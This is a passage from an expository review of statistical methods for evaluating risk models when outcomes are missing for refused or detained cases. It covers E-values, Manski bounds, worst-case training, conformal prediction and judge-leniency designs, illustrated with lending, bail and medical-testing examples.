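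The robustness values differed so much mainly because the estimated effects differed in size. The feature's estimated effect on general performance was only about 0.03 standard deviations, which even a weak confounder could cancel out. Its estimated effect on the targeted outcome was 3.6 standard deviations, which almost no confounder could reduce to zero. The feature did greatly reduce the targeted outcome, so the analysis was right that the effect was not zero. But moving the estimate to its true value took only about a fifth of the bias needed to move it to zero.

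Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing estimates against other values that matter for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment. They also suggest checking how well the covariates predict the outcome. Among computers with the feature, the model for the targeted outcome had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and this was a clearer warning than the robustness value. Sensitivity analysis can also give the right warning, as in an earlier study of job-training data that they cite, where the estimates that looked most fragile were also the most biased.

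### The dispute over E-values

The E-value is the most disputed breakdown value. In 2019, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum argued in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that calculating it automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They recommended checking whether a study dealt with known confounders, discussing which unknown ones might exist in that field, and using established sensitivity analyses with carefully chosen assumptions.

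VanderWeele, one of the E-value's inventors, responded with two colleagues in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019). In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), the critics, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, examined how researchers used E-values by comparing papers that reported them with others from the same journal issues. Few of the papers with E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, but those that did had E-values similar in size to those that did not.

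VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accepted that the study had documented misuse and called for reporting guidelines. They also noted that 52 of the 69 comparison papers had not discussed unmeasured confounding at all. Cinelli and Hazlett found that only four of 64 non-experimental papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 included a formal sensitivity analysis. If researchers did not calculate E-values mechanically, they might therefore do no sensitivity analysis instead of a careful one.

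Some later papers use E-values carefully and others do not. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* cites an E-value of 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect, but a risk ratio of just about 1.04 is enough to reach it.

Two medical papers from 2026 interpret the same E-value differently. Each reports an E-value of 1.16 for the confidence limit nearest to no effect, which means that a very weak confounder could make the result statistically insignificant. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* cites this as part of the evidence that its findings are robust. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* calls the robustness "only modest" and states that an E-value is not evidence of causality.

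### Using sensitivity results in compliance rulings

A weak justification for the assumed strength of confounding matters more when the result has legal consequences. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether a lender's model discriminates. The lender would publish a causal graph in advance and mark each path from a protected characteristic, such as gender, to the decision as allowed or forbidden. An auditor would then estimate the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed along the forbidden paths alone, with a proposed limit of 5%.

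To allow for hidden confounding, the auditor adds a hypothetical yes-or-no confounder and increases its strength in steps from 0 to 1.5. In the main test, the lower confidence limit for the share never fell below about 21%. Kareem and Çeliktaş conclude that a ruling of "NonCompliant" would be robust to modest confounding.

This evidence is limited. The 10,000 applicants were simulated, and the researchers had built a direct penalty for gender into the data. The test shows that the method can still detect strong discrimination when a confounder is present. The researchers did not report the same test for their simulated lenders without forbidden paths, so it is unclear how often hidden confounding would lead the method to report discrimination where there is none. They also gave no reason for stopping at a confounding strength of 1.5.

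In a second test, on 1,000 German credit records, the estimated share was 20% and the lower limit stayed at or above 17%. But nobody knows the true share in those records, and the analysis assumed that a forbidden direct path existed.

The causal graph can affect the estimate even more than the confounder does. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the direct path from the graph, the estimated share in the simulated data fell from 43% to 1.2%, and the method missed the discrimination. A lender could therefore pass the audit by leaving that path out of its graph. The researchers recommend that experts verify the graph.

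A regulator would also have to decide how strong a confounder a ruling must withstand. The lender would want a high limit, because that would make an accusation harder to sustain, and its accuser would want a low one. Cinelli and Hazlett oppose using sensitivity analysis for automatic judgements of any kind. If a regulator did use it, choosing the benchmark covariates before anyone saw the results would at least prevent either side from picking the ones that suited its case.

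## Bounds on risk scores and on their measured accuracy

A bank that cannot determine an applicant's exact risk can still calculate a range for it. The same method gives a range for the accuracy of any model that predicts that risk. The width of these ranges depends on what the bank assumes about the applicants it refused.

### Bounds without assumptions

Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski worked out what an analyst can conclude from records with missing outcomes without assuming anything about those outcomes. In the loan example, the 700 approved applicants produced 70 defaults. If none of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, the risk for this application is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 370 in 1,000, or 37%. The records are consistent with any risk from 7% to 37%, including the true 19%.

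The width of this range equals the share of cases with no recorded outcome. In the earlier example of heart patients, doctors tested only one in ten people with a normal ECG, and a quarter of those tested were ill. Without assumptions, the illness rate for everyone with a normal ECG could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%. Manski's bounds are therefore most useful where past decision-makers selected nearly everyone. The bounds always include the rate among the selected cases, so they can never show that this rate is wrong for the whole group.

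If lending is profitable only below a 15% risk, the bank cannot decide from a range of 7% to 37%. It can narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants would have defaulted at between half and twice the rate of approved ones, which means between 5% and 20%. The risk for all applicants is then between 8.5% and 13%, the same range that Tan's model gave when Λ was 2. The bank would approve the application, but this would be a mistake, because refused applicants would in fact have defaulted at four times the rate of approved ones, which puts the true risk above the range.

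The second range is 4.5 points wide, compared with 30 for the first, but the narrowing comes entirely from the assumption, which is false even though it is consistent with the records. If the bank had allowed the refused applicants' rate to be up to four times the approved applicants' rate, its range would have been 8.5% to 19%. That range just includes the true rate, but it would not have settled the lending decision.

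### Where the assumptions can come from

Rambachan and colleagues put many such assumptions into one framework by expressing them as limits on the confounding function δ(x), the refused applicants' risk minus the approved applicants' risk. The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit, and the earlier error formula converts these into limits on the true risk. Setting both to zero assumes unconfoundedness. In the loan example, limits of −0.1 and 0.9 give Manski's range. Useful assumptions fall between these extremes, and the limits can differ between types of applicant.

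An analyst can set the limits by bounding the ratio between the two groups' risks, as in the example of half to twice the approved rate. Lenders have long done this informally, by raising the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among those they rejected. Kleinberg and colleagues took a similar approach to bail, varying the assumed rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court. Rambachan and colleagues point out that people may find a ratio of outcomes easier to judge than a limit on how hidden facts changed a decision, especially when the decision combines several people's choices, such as a lender's and an applicant's. Rambachan and colleagues also show that Tan's and Rosenbaum's models each imply particular limits on the outcome ratio, so an analyst who prefers those models can still use the framework.

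A proxy outcome that is recorded even for refused applicants can provide these bounds. Researchers have used default on a credit card as a proxy for default on a mortgage, and patients' later health as a proxy for a condition they were not tested for. The key assumption is that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among approved ones.

Suppose a credit bureau tells the bank that 35% of its refused applicants later defaulted on a credit card. Among approved applicants, card default matched loan default 90% of the time. If the same holds for the refused, the proxy is wrong for 10% of them, so their loan default rate must be within 10 points of 35%. The loan default rate for all applicants is then between 14.5% and 20.5%. This range includes the true 19% and is much narrower than Manski's. But the assumption could easily fail, because some people who cannot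 get a loan may borrow more on their cards and default on them for that reason alone.

An instrument can also provide bounds. If applicants were assigned to officers at random and one officer approved 95% of them, Manski's bounds for that officer's applicants would be five percentage points wide, and they would also apply to the other officers' applicants. With several officers, the bank can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

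### Bounds on error and calibration

Once the analyst has limits on risk, limits on mean squared error follow. If a model gives forecast s, the average squared error for people with that forecast is

s² + (1 − 2s) × true risk

For the bank's 10% forecast, the expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.8 × the true risk. If the true risk is between 8.5% and 13%, the error is between 0.078 and 0.114. Under Manski's wider range, it is between 0.066 and 0.306. The real error is 0.162, so an analyst who made the assumption behind the narrower range would be wrong about both the applicants' risk and the model's accuracy.

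The error is highest at the top of the range of possible true risks when the forecast is below 50%, and at the bottom when the forecast is above 50%. To find the worst case for a whole model, the analyst picks the worse end of the range for each type of applicant and averages the resulting errors.

Calibration is just as simple, because the bank knows how many applicants received each forecast. Only the number of defaults is uncertain.

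### Why true and false positive rates are different

The true positive rate is the share of future defaulters that a model flags as risky. The false positive rate is the share it flags among people who would repay. Both are harder to bound because the bank doesn't know how many flagged applicants would default or how many applicants would default in total.

Suppose a model gives each applicant one of two forecasts, and the bank flags everyone with the higher one. The analyst assumes that refused applicants are between one and two times as likely to default as approved applicants with the same forecast.

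| Forecast | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused | Possible defaults among refused | Possible defaults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 300 | 30 to 60 | 100 to 130 |
| 30% (flagged) | 400 | 120 | 600 | 180 to 360 | 300 to 480 |

If the analyst bounded the numerator and denominator separately, the true positive rate would appear to range from 49% (300/610) to 120% (480/400). The upper figure is impossible because it includes 480 defaults among flagged applicants in the numerator but only 300 in the denominator.

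The numerator and denominator of the true positive rate must use the same assumed risks. The rate is highest when the flagged applicants are as risky as possible and the others as safe as possible, which gives 480/580, or 83%. The opposite case gives the lowest rate, 300/430, or 70%. Assuming the lowest risk for everyone gives 75%, and assuming the highest gives 79%, so checking only these two cases understates the range. The false positive rate is between 37% and 45% by the same method.

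In this example, one can find the extreme scenarios by hand. That is harder for related measures, such as the average forecast among people who default, because it is not obvious which applicants should get the high risk. Rambachan and colleagues treat all of these as linear-fractional programs, which maximise or minimise a ratio of two weighted sums. A technique from 1962 converts each into an ordinary linear program that standard software can solve. Repeating the calculation for many flagging thresholds gives bounds on the whole curve that AUC summarises.

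The analyst must also estimate the inputs, such as each applicant's chance of approval. Standard methods give confidence intervals for the bounds on mean squared error and calibration. Errors in the estimated limits add further uncertainty to the bounds on true and false positive rates. In simulations with 500 to 2,500 cases, the average estimates of the bounds on the true positive rate were still within 0.004 of the correct values.

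### From a range to a decision

A bank that can only narrow an applicant's risk to between 8.5% and 19% still has to accept or reject the application. Rambachan and colleagues study the decision rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $150 and a default costs it $850, so the bank breaks even at a 15% risk of default. If it counts only gains and losses on loans it makes, the worst case is a 19% risk. It would then lose an average of $40 per loan, so it should refuse to lend.

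A public lender might also count it as a $150 loss to refuse someone who would have repaid, and as an $850 gain to avoid a default. The worst case for refusing is then the lowest possible risk, 8.5%, at which refusing loses an average of $65 per applicant. Lending loses at most $40 on average, so this lender should approve the application, although that is the wrong choice at the true risk of 19%. Two lenders with the same range of possible risks can therefore reach opposite decisions if they value a wrongful refusal differently.

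### Loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to 372,346 personal loan applications submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. The bank funded about a third of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Some applications went unfunded because the applicant declined the bank's offer, so one likely hidden variable was whether the applicant had a better offer elsewhere.

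With two thirds of the outcomes missing, Manski's bounds on the default rate for all applications would run from about 0.7% to 67%. The researchers instead assumed that unfunded applications were between 1 and M times as risky as funded ones with the same covariates, and they varied M.

They first built a risk score from the upper bound, allowing unfunded applications to be up to twice as risky, and compared it with a standard score that used only funded loans. If the bank funded the third of applications with the lowest scores, switching scores would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. Of the applications that the standard score placed in the fifth-lowest tenth, the upper-bound score moved 18.7% to the lowest three tenths or the highest three.

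The order changes even though the same multiple applies to everyone, because the multiple affects only the unfunded share of each type of application. Suppose the multiple is 2. If 3% of loans of one type default and the bank funded 90% of those applications, the upper bound is 3.3%. If 2% of loans of another type default but the bank funded only 20% of those applications, the upper bound is 3.6%. The score based on the upper bound therefore penalises types of applicant that the bank rarely funded. There was no way to check which ranking was better, since nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid.

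The researchers then measured the accuracy of a standard score under different assumptions.

| Unfunded applications at most | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| As risky as funded ones | 0.143 | 0.637 |
| 1.5 times as risky | not given | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| Twice as risky | 0.138 to 0.182 | not given |

The errors are surprisingly large, since a forecast of zero for everyone has a mean squared error of only 0.02 if 2.0% of loans default. The lower limit of 0.138 is also below 0.143, which can happen under these assumptions only if some forecasts are above 50%. A much higher default rate in the evaluation data than among the bank's loans could explain both results. The changes in error between assumptions are therefore easier to interpret than the errors themselves.

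These figures date from May 2024. Rambachan's CV (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, and the published figures may differ.

### Comparing accuracy between groups

Among funded loans in the Australian study, the score was less accurate for people with lower incomes. The mean squared error was 0.169 for applications below the median income, about 24% higher than the 0.136 for those above it.

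This gap persists under moderate confounding. The ranges for the two income groups begin to overlap only when unfunded applications can be 1.69 times as risky as funded ones, so 1.69 is the breakdown value for the claim that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants. Whether the difference in risk could be that large depends on what the bank knew. In the loan example, the refused applicants were four times as risky, so a gap with a breakdown value of 1.69 would not establish a difference in accuracy.

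The score's AUC differed little between the income groups. It was 0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher ones, and the two groups' ranges overlapped almost completely once unfunded applications could be 1.25 times as risky. AUC and mean squared error can disagree because mean squared error tends to be larger in a group where defaults are more common, even if the model ranks people equally well in both groups. An auditor's choice to report only one of these measures therefore affects the verdict, even before the auditor makes any assumption about confounding.

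Hidden confounding makes a model's accuracy more uncertain for groups that past decision-makers refused more often. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for applicants from two neighbourhoods, and 10% of approved applicants default in each. Officers refused 30% of applicants from the first neighbourhood and 5% from the second. If refused applicants could be between one and four times as risky as approved ones, the true risk across all applicants is between 10% and 19% in the first neighbourhood and between 10% and 11.5% in the second. The model looks equally well calibrated for both on the bank's records, but it may seriously underestimate risk in the first.

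The possible gap between the neighbourhoods also depends on whether the analyst lets the ratio differ between them. If it can differ, the risk in the first neighbourhood could be from 1.5 points lower to 9 points higher than in the second, but if it must be the same in both, the risk in the first is between zero and 7.5 points higher. The Australian study's breakdown value of 1.69 comes from comparing two separate ranges, which allows the ratio to differ. An auditor with good reason to think that officers used hidden information in the same way for both income groups might therefore find that the gap persists under confounding stronger than 1.69.

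Many fairness methods for missing outcomes still assume unconfoundedness. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) examines how much fairness varies among models that have similar overall accuracy but can make very different predictions for individuals. This could help a lender find a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. But Rambachan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2021 paper, list it among the methods that assume past decisions were unconfounded given the covariates.

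Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) drop that assumption in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of trade-offs at which a model cannot be made fairer without becoming less accurate. With unconfoundedness, the records identify the frontier exactly. If decision-makers could have selected cases in any way, the records only limit the frontier to a region, and the paper derives the sharp region for certain measures of error. A regulator may then be unable to tell from a lender's records whether the lender could have used a fairer model without losing accuracy.

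### Training a score for the worst case

Researchers can also use bounds to train the model. Edmonds and colleagues, whose work on homelessness services was discussed earlier, train a risk score to perform as well as possible under the worst confounding their assumptions allow.

They want to predict what happens to people without help, so they train on people who received none. The standard method weights these people to represent everyone, as in the earlier example of hospital scans. Because hidden confounding makes the right weights uncertain, the new method considers every set of weights that meets four conditions:

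- The weights add up to the size of the whole population.
- The weighted group has nearly the same mix of covariates as the whole population.
- Each person's odds of going without help are within a factor of Λ of the odds estimated from the records, as in Tan's model.
- The average risk without help is at least as high as the standard method estimates.

The last condition, which the paper calls historical rationality, reflects the belief that caseworkers used what they learned in conversation to help people who were worse off than their records suggested. The method then chooses the score that fits best under the most damaging set of weights.

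In the loan example, if the true risk is between 8.5% and 13%, the score with the best worst-case fit is 13%. If the range is 8.5% to 19%, that score is 19%, which happens to be correct. For a single type of applicant, it is always the end of the range closest to 50%, or 50% itself if the range includes it. Worst-case training therefore makes forecasts less confident, which helps if the confounding is real and strong but does harm if it is not.

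#### How well the scores were calibrated

The researchers tested the method on 15 public datasets, covering subjects from credit card default to wine quality. They treated each dataset's label as the outcome a person would have without help, and simulated who received help. People who would do badly without help were more likely to get it, even among people with the same covariates, so the outcome without help was itself the hidden confounder.

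The table shows results for three strengths of confounding. The first column gives the odds of going without help for people who would do well, divided by the odds for similar people who would do badly. The worst-case methods used this ratio as Λ. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and actual rates. The last column shows how much the new method's forecasts improved on guessing 50% for everyone, where 100% would be perfect.

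| Odds ratio | Calibration error, doubly robust | Calibration error, older worst-case method | Calibration error, new method | Improvement on guessing, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.121 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.145 | 10% |
| 55 | 0.235 | 0.163 | 0.167 | 1% |

A model trained with everyone's true outcomes had a calibration error of 0.050 and improved on guessing by 33%.

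The paper's headline result, a 28.9% reduction in calibration error compared with the doubly robust method, comes from the last row, where the confounding was so strong that the new score was barely better than guessing. The doubly robust score was much worse than guessing. The older worst-case method, which uses only the first and third conditions, was slightly better calibrated than the new one. The new method's advantage over both is clearer in the first two rows.

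Rankings improved less than calibration. At the strongest level of confounding, the new score's rank correlation with the best possible ranking was 0.50, compared with 0.48 for the doubly robust method. A housing agency with few places to offer needs a good ranking more than exact probabilities, so it might gain little from the new score.

The method also calibrates worse than standard methods when there is no hidden confounding. The standard methods had calibration errors of 0.059 to 0.066 in that case, while the new method's error was 0.074 when Λ was 2.7 and 0.109 when Λ was 7.4.

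The historical rationality condition can also make calibration worse. In one test, the researchers reversed the confounding, so that hidden information led decision-makers to help people who needed it less. The calibration error was 0.149 with the condition, 0.111 without it, and 0.119 for the doubly robust method. An agency should therefore include the condition only if it has good reason to trust its caseworkers' judgement.

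These tests are only partly realistic. The covariates and outcomes were real, but the researchers assigned help using a formula whose pattern Tan's model describes well. They also knew how strong the confounding was when they set Λ. Using real outcomes as the hidden confounder let them check the answers, but a caseworker's impression of someone's resilience would predict the outcome much less accurately. No test used records from a homelessness service. Each test used 1,500 training cases, and the method may be slow on large datasets because the number of constraints in the calculation grows with the square of the number of cases.

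### Using known disease rates

Facts about a whole population can narrow the bounds without requiring a guess about how strong the confounding is. For example, public health statistics may show how common a disease is among everyone, including people doctors never tested.

In the ECG example, doctors tested everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 10% of them were ill. Suppose half of all patients have an abnormal ECG, and a separate survey shows that 6.7% of all patients are ill. The rate among patients with a normal ECG must then be 3.4%, because the average of 10% and 3.4% is 6.7%. Without the survey, we could say only that this rate was between 2.5% and 92.5%.

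This works so well only because a single group has missing outcomes. If doctors had also left some patients with abnormal ECGs untested, the survey would determine the average risk across both groups but not the risk in each. Developers would then need a further constraint, such as an assumption about how doctors choose whom to test.

A developer might assume that doctors test patients mainly according to risk, and that any departures from this depend on a few known factors. For example, a national screening programme may invite everyone over 50, which makes older people more likely to have a test than their risk alone would justify. If age is the only such factor, then among people of the same age, those whom doctors test less often must be at lower risk. A statistical model can combine this assumption with the known disease rate to estimate both the risk for tested and untested patients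 and how far testing departs from risk.

Both constraints can be wrong. If the survey covered a slightly healthier population and put the disease rate at 5.7%, the estimate for patients with a normal ECG would fall from 3.4% to 1.4%. A one-percentage-point error in the survey becomes a two-point error in the estimate because the whole error falls on half of the patients. People who volunteer for medical studies are often healthier than average, so a national disease rate may not apply to a study's participants.

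The assumption about testing could do more damage. If doctors test poorer patients less often than their risk warrants, and the model does not allow income to affect testing directly, the lack of tests will lower the model's estimates of these patients' risk. The model would then recommend even fewer tests for them. Developers should therefore let testing depend directly on any factor that might have led doctors to neglect a group, even though each extra factor makes the constraint less informative.

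### Prediction sets for individuals

For outcomes measured in amounts, such as money repaid or months survived, a developer can calculate a range for each person that should contain their own outcome with, say, 90% probability. This is useful because a range for average risk does not show how much one person's outcome could vary.

Conformal prediction is a common way to put a range around a prediction. Suppose a lender predicts how much each borrower will repay in the first year, then checks the forecasts on approved loans that it held out from training. If 90% of those forecasts were within $1,500 of the amount repaid, the lender can give each new borrower a range of $1,500 either side of the forecast. The range should be right for about 90% of new borrowers if they resemble the approved ones, but it can be wrong more often for applicants whom officers would have refused for a reason that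 wasn't recorded.

Jin, Ren and Candès extended conformal prediction to allow for hidden confounding under Tan's model. Their main idea follows from the limit described earlier, that among people with the same covariates, any outcome is at most Λ times as common in the refused group as in the approved group. If Λ is 2, large forecast errors can be at most twice as common among refused applicants. To keep such errors to at most 10% in that group, the lender needs a range that contains the outcomes of 95% of approved borrowers. If 95% of the forecasts for approved borrowers were within $2,400 of the outcome, the range for refused applicants should extend $2,400 either side of the forecast. If Λ is 4, the range would need to contain the outcomes of 97.5% of approved borrowers.

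The method works with any prediction model, although an inaccurate one produces wide ranges. It still needs a limit on hidden confounding and good estimates of each person's chance of approval. The 90% holds only on average, so the ranges could contain the outcome more often for some kinds of applicant and less often for others.

Jin, Ren and Candès also use these ranges to calculate breakdown values for claims about individuals, such as the claim that a treatment helps a particular patient. Two patients with the same estimated benefit can have very different breakdown values, for example because one patient's outcome is harder to predict.

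Prediction sets are less useful for yes-or-no outcomes. In the loan example with a Λ of 2, up to 13% of applicants might default, so a set containing only "repays" would be right at least 87% of the time. Because this guarantee is below the 90% target, the lender would have to give every applicant a set containing both "repays" and "defaults", which is always right but uninformative.

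## Using strict and lenient decision-makers to recover missing outcomes

If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, every judge sees a similar mix of people, even in traits that affect risk but are missing from the file. A lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court then learns whether people like them return to court. This method doesn't require recording the hidden variable or guessing how strong its effect is.

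### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses these extra outcomes to compare a model with a strict judge. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |

The comparison has four steps.

1. Take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, all of whom have a recorded outcome.
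2. Rank them by predicted risk, using a model trained on other cases.
3. Let the model detain the 20 with the highest predicted risk. This leaves 70 released, the same number as for the strict judge.
4. Count how many of those 70 missed court.

Suppose 9 of the 20 defendants the model would have detained missed court. That leaves 9 missed appearances among the other 70, compared with 12 for the strict judge. The strict judge avoided 6 missed appearances by detaining 20 more people than the lenient judge, and the model would have avoided 9 by detaining the same number.

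This calculation uses only recorded outcomes. The lenient judge may have used hidden information to choose the 90, but the calculation starts from those 90 and doesn't require knowing what the others would have done. Distorted training labels don't invalidate the comparison either, because a model that ranked people badly as a result would detain the wrong 20 and do worse.

However, contraction tests a joint policy, in which the lenient judge detains 10 people and the model then detains 20 more, rather than the model alone. Suppose the model alone would detain only 4 of those 10. To reach 30 detentions, it would have to detain 26 of the other 90 defendants instead of 20. If 2 of the additional 6 had missed court, 7 missed appearances would remain on record. The 6 people whom the lenient judge detained but the model would release have no recorded outcomes. They could bring the total to anything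 from 7 to 13, so the model alone might do worse than the strict judge.

The method also cannot test release rates above that of the most lenient judge, here 90%. It can be imprecise because it uses only the most lenient judge's cases. With 100 defendants per judge, the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

In the draft *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis considers it a major drawback that contraction needs judges at each release rate of interest. Mathioudakis instead proposes estimating each defendant's risk from released defendants with the same covariates, which gives an answer at any release rate and does not require random assignment. But this method assumes unconfoundedness, an assumption contraction was designed to avoid.

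### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, and set aside 203,338 of them for a final check. In the remaining cases, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Missing a court date was the study's main outcome because, under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return.

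The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age. It did not use race.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again, whatever the judges had seen in them. This result requires no assumption about detained defendants.

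That alone doesn't show that a model would choose better, so the researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency, comparing judges who worked in the same borough at similar times. The most lenient group released about 83% of defendants. The table shows what the stricter groups achieved by detaining more people, and what the model would have achieved by choosing whom to detain from those the most lenient group released.

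| Judges | Extra detentions, as a share of all defendants | Fall in missed court dates | Fall if the model chose the extra detentions | Extra detentions the model would need to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Middle | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 points |
| Second strictest | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 points |
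| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 points |

In each row, the model could have matched the stricter judges with at most about half as many extra detentions. The extra people these judges detained came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If the judges had started with the riskiest defendants and worked down, the model would have offered little improvement.

#### Estimates for the whole court

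The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation, which estimates what would happen if the model decided every case. For defendants whom judges had detained, the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with those of released defendants with the same predicted risk. On that basis, the model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without detaining more people, or reduce detentions by about 42% without more missed court dates. Violent crime would also fall, and the court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

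These estimates assume that detained defendants were no riskier than their records suggested, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked how much the results depended on this assumption. Random assignment allowed them to start by comparing strict and lenient judges. In the earlier example, the lenient judge released 20 more people than the strict judge and had 6 more missed appearances, so the people whom only the lenient judge would release seem to have a 30% risk. The researchers used the same kind of comparison to estimate how far the actual risk of such people exceeded their predicted risk. They then assumed that the gap was several times larger among people whom even lenient judges detained. In the most extreme case, they assumed that everyone in that group would have missed court.

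The estimated benefit shrinks as the assumed gap grows. The judges' decisions led to about 11.2 missed appearances for every 100 defendants, so a 25% reduction means 2.8 fewer. Suppose the model would release 10 of every 100 people the judges had detained. The benefit would disappear if those 10 missed court roughly 28 percentage points more often than released defendants with the same predicted risk. In the loan example, the gap between refused and approved applicants was 30 points. Confounding that strong would eliminate the gains in the simulation but would not affect the results in the table.

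According to Courthouse News, in *can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan later analysed the same 758,027 cases and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review wider research on criminal courts and conclude that comparisons between algorithms and judges have had mixed results. They note that experiments give people and algorithms comparable tasks but leave out much of what real judges see, while studies of real decisions must deal with missing outcomes.

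### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge released every defendant, that judge's records would show the average risk among all the court's defendants. No such judge exists, but an analyst can extrapolate from how outcomes change as judges become more lenient. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 24%, 27% and 30% of the people they release miss court. The points lie on a straight line that reaches 33% at a release rate of 100%.

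This estimate implies that the defendants whom the third judge detained have a 60% risk of missing an appearance. The 90% who were released contribute 27 missed appearances per 100 defendants (0.9 × 30), so the other 10 must contribute 6. Nothing in the data confirms the 60% figure. If the detained defendants' risk were 80%, the overall rate would be 35%, and without any assumption about them it could be anywhere from 27% to 37%. Extrapolation therefore replaces the range from the previous section's instrument-based bounds with a single figure, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

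Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this approach to estimate average misconduct risk separately for white and Black defendants in New York City, which let them compare release rates for defendants with the same risk. They attributed two-thirds of the difference in release rates between the two groups to unequal treatment of defendants with equal risk.

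#### Correcting a model trained on released defendants

The same researchers then applied the approach to prediction models in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), using 567,687 cases handled by 265 New York judges. The judges released 72% of the defendants, and 30% of those released missed court or were arrested again.

The standard model was a linear regression of misconduct on 12 facts, including age, past convictions and the current charge. The researchers trained it on released defendants and then used it to score everyone. To correct it for the missing outcomes, they relied on a convenient property of linear regression, which is that its coefficients depend only on certain averages:

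coefficients = E[XX′]⁻¹ × E[XY(1)]

The first term involves only the covariates, which the court records for everyone. The second contains the average product of each covariate and the outcome. For a yes-or-no covariate such as a past felony conviction, this is the share of all defendants who have a conviction and would commit misconduct if released. The researchers calculated these averages among the people each judge released, plotted them against the judges' release rates, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They could then fit the regression as if they had outcomes for every defendant, without predicting what any particular detained person would have done.

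The corrected model's mean squared error was about 12.5% lower than the standard model's 0.24. The corrected model was guaranteed to have the lower error, because linear regression chooses the coefficients with the lowest squared error and the researchers measured error with the same extrapolated averages they had used to fit that model. Only the size of the improvement is informative. It is surprisingly large, which suggests that training on released defendants had made the standard model much less accurate. For the error to fall by that much, the two models' forecasts must differ by about 17 percentage points for a typical defendant (the square root of 0.24 × 0.125). Some of that difference could come from the extrapolation if the curves are wrong near 100%.

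The study also found that the standard model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher, on average, than white defendants who would have had the same misconduct outcome if released. Correcting for missing outcomes made almost no difference, because the gap came mainly from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct outcome, and a conviction raised the model's score.

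The researchers removed the gap by adjusting the inputs. For each input, they estimated how much it differed by race among defendants with the same outcome, and subtracted that difference from the values for Black defendants. Any linear model built from the adjusted inputs has no average gap of this kind. The resulting model's error was still 12.1% lower than the standard model's. Making the same adjustments using only released defendants left little of the gap, so the hidden selection seems to have mattered much more for accuracy than for this measure of fairness.

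The estimated racial gap in the standard model ranged from 2.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the curve. The estimate for the corrected model varied more, from 2.1 points with a straight line to 2.7 with the researchers' preferred flexible curve and 4.2 with a quadratic one.

### Random assignment and other effects of the judge

All these uses of judge leniency depend on judges receiving comparable cases. If the strict judge in the contraction example had worked night shifts with riskier defendants, the 12 missed appearances might be due to the cases rather than the judge's choices.

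In New York, supervising judges set a rota, but individual judges can ask for particular days or shifts. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared only judges who worked in the same courtroom, on the same shift and day of the week, and in the same month and year. They then checked whether lenient judges had received defendants with different characteristics. Most differences were tiny, and a joint test found no significant imbalance (p = 0.12). Such checks cover only recorded characteristics, so the argument that assignment was random with respect to everything else depends on how the rota works. That argument would not apply to a bank where officers handle their own regular customers.

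Contraction is also valid only if judges affect the outcome through the release decision alone. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) gives the counterexample of a judge who encourages defendants or helps them in other ways. If lenient judges were also better at persuading people to return, contraction would underestimate how many missed appearances would result from using the model at a strict judge's hearings.

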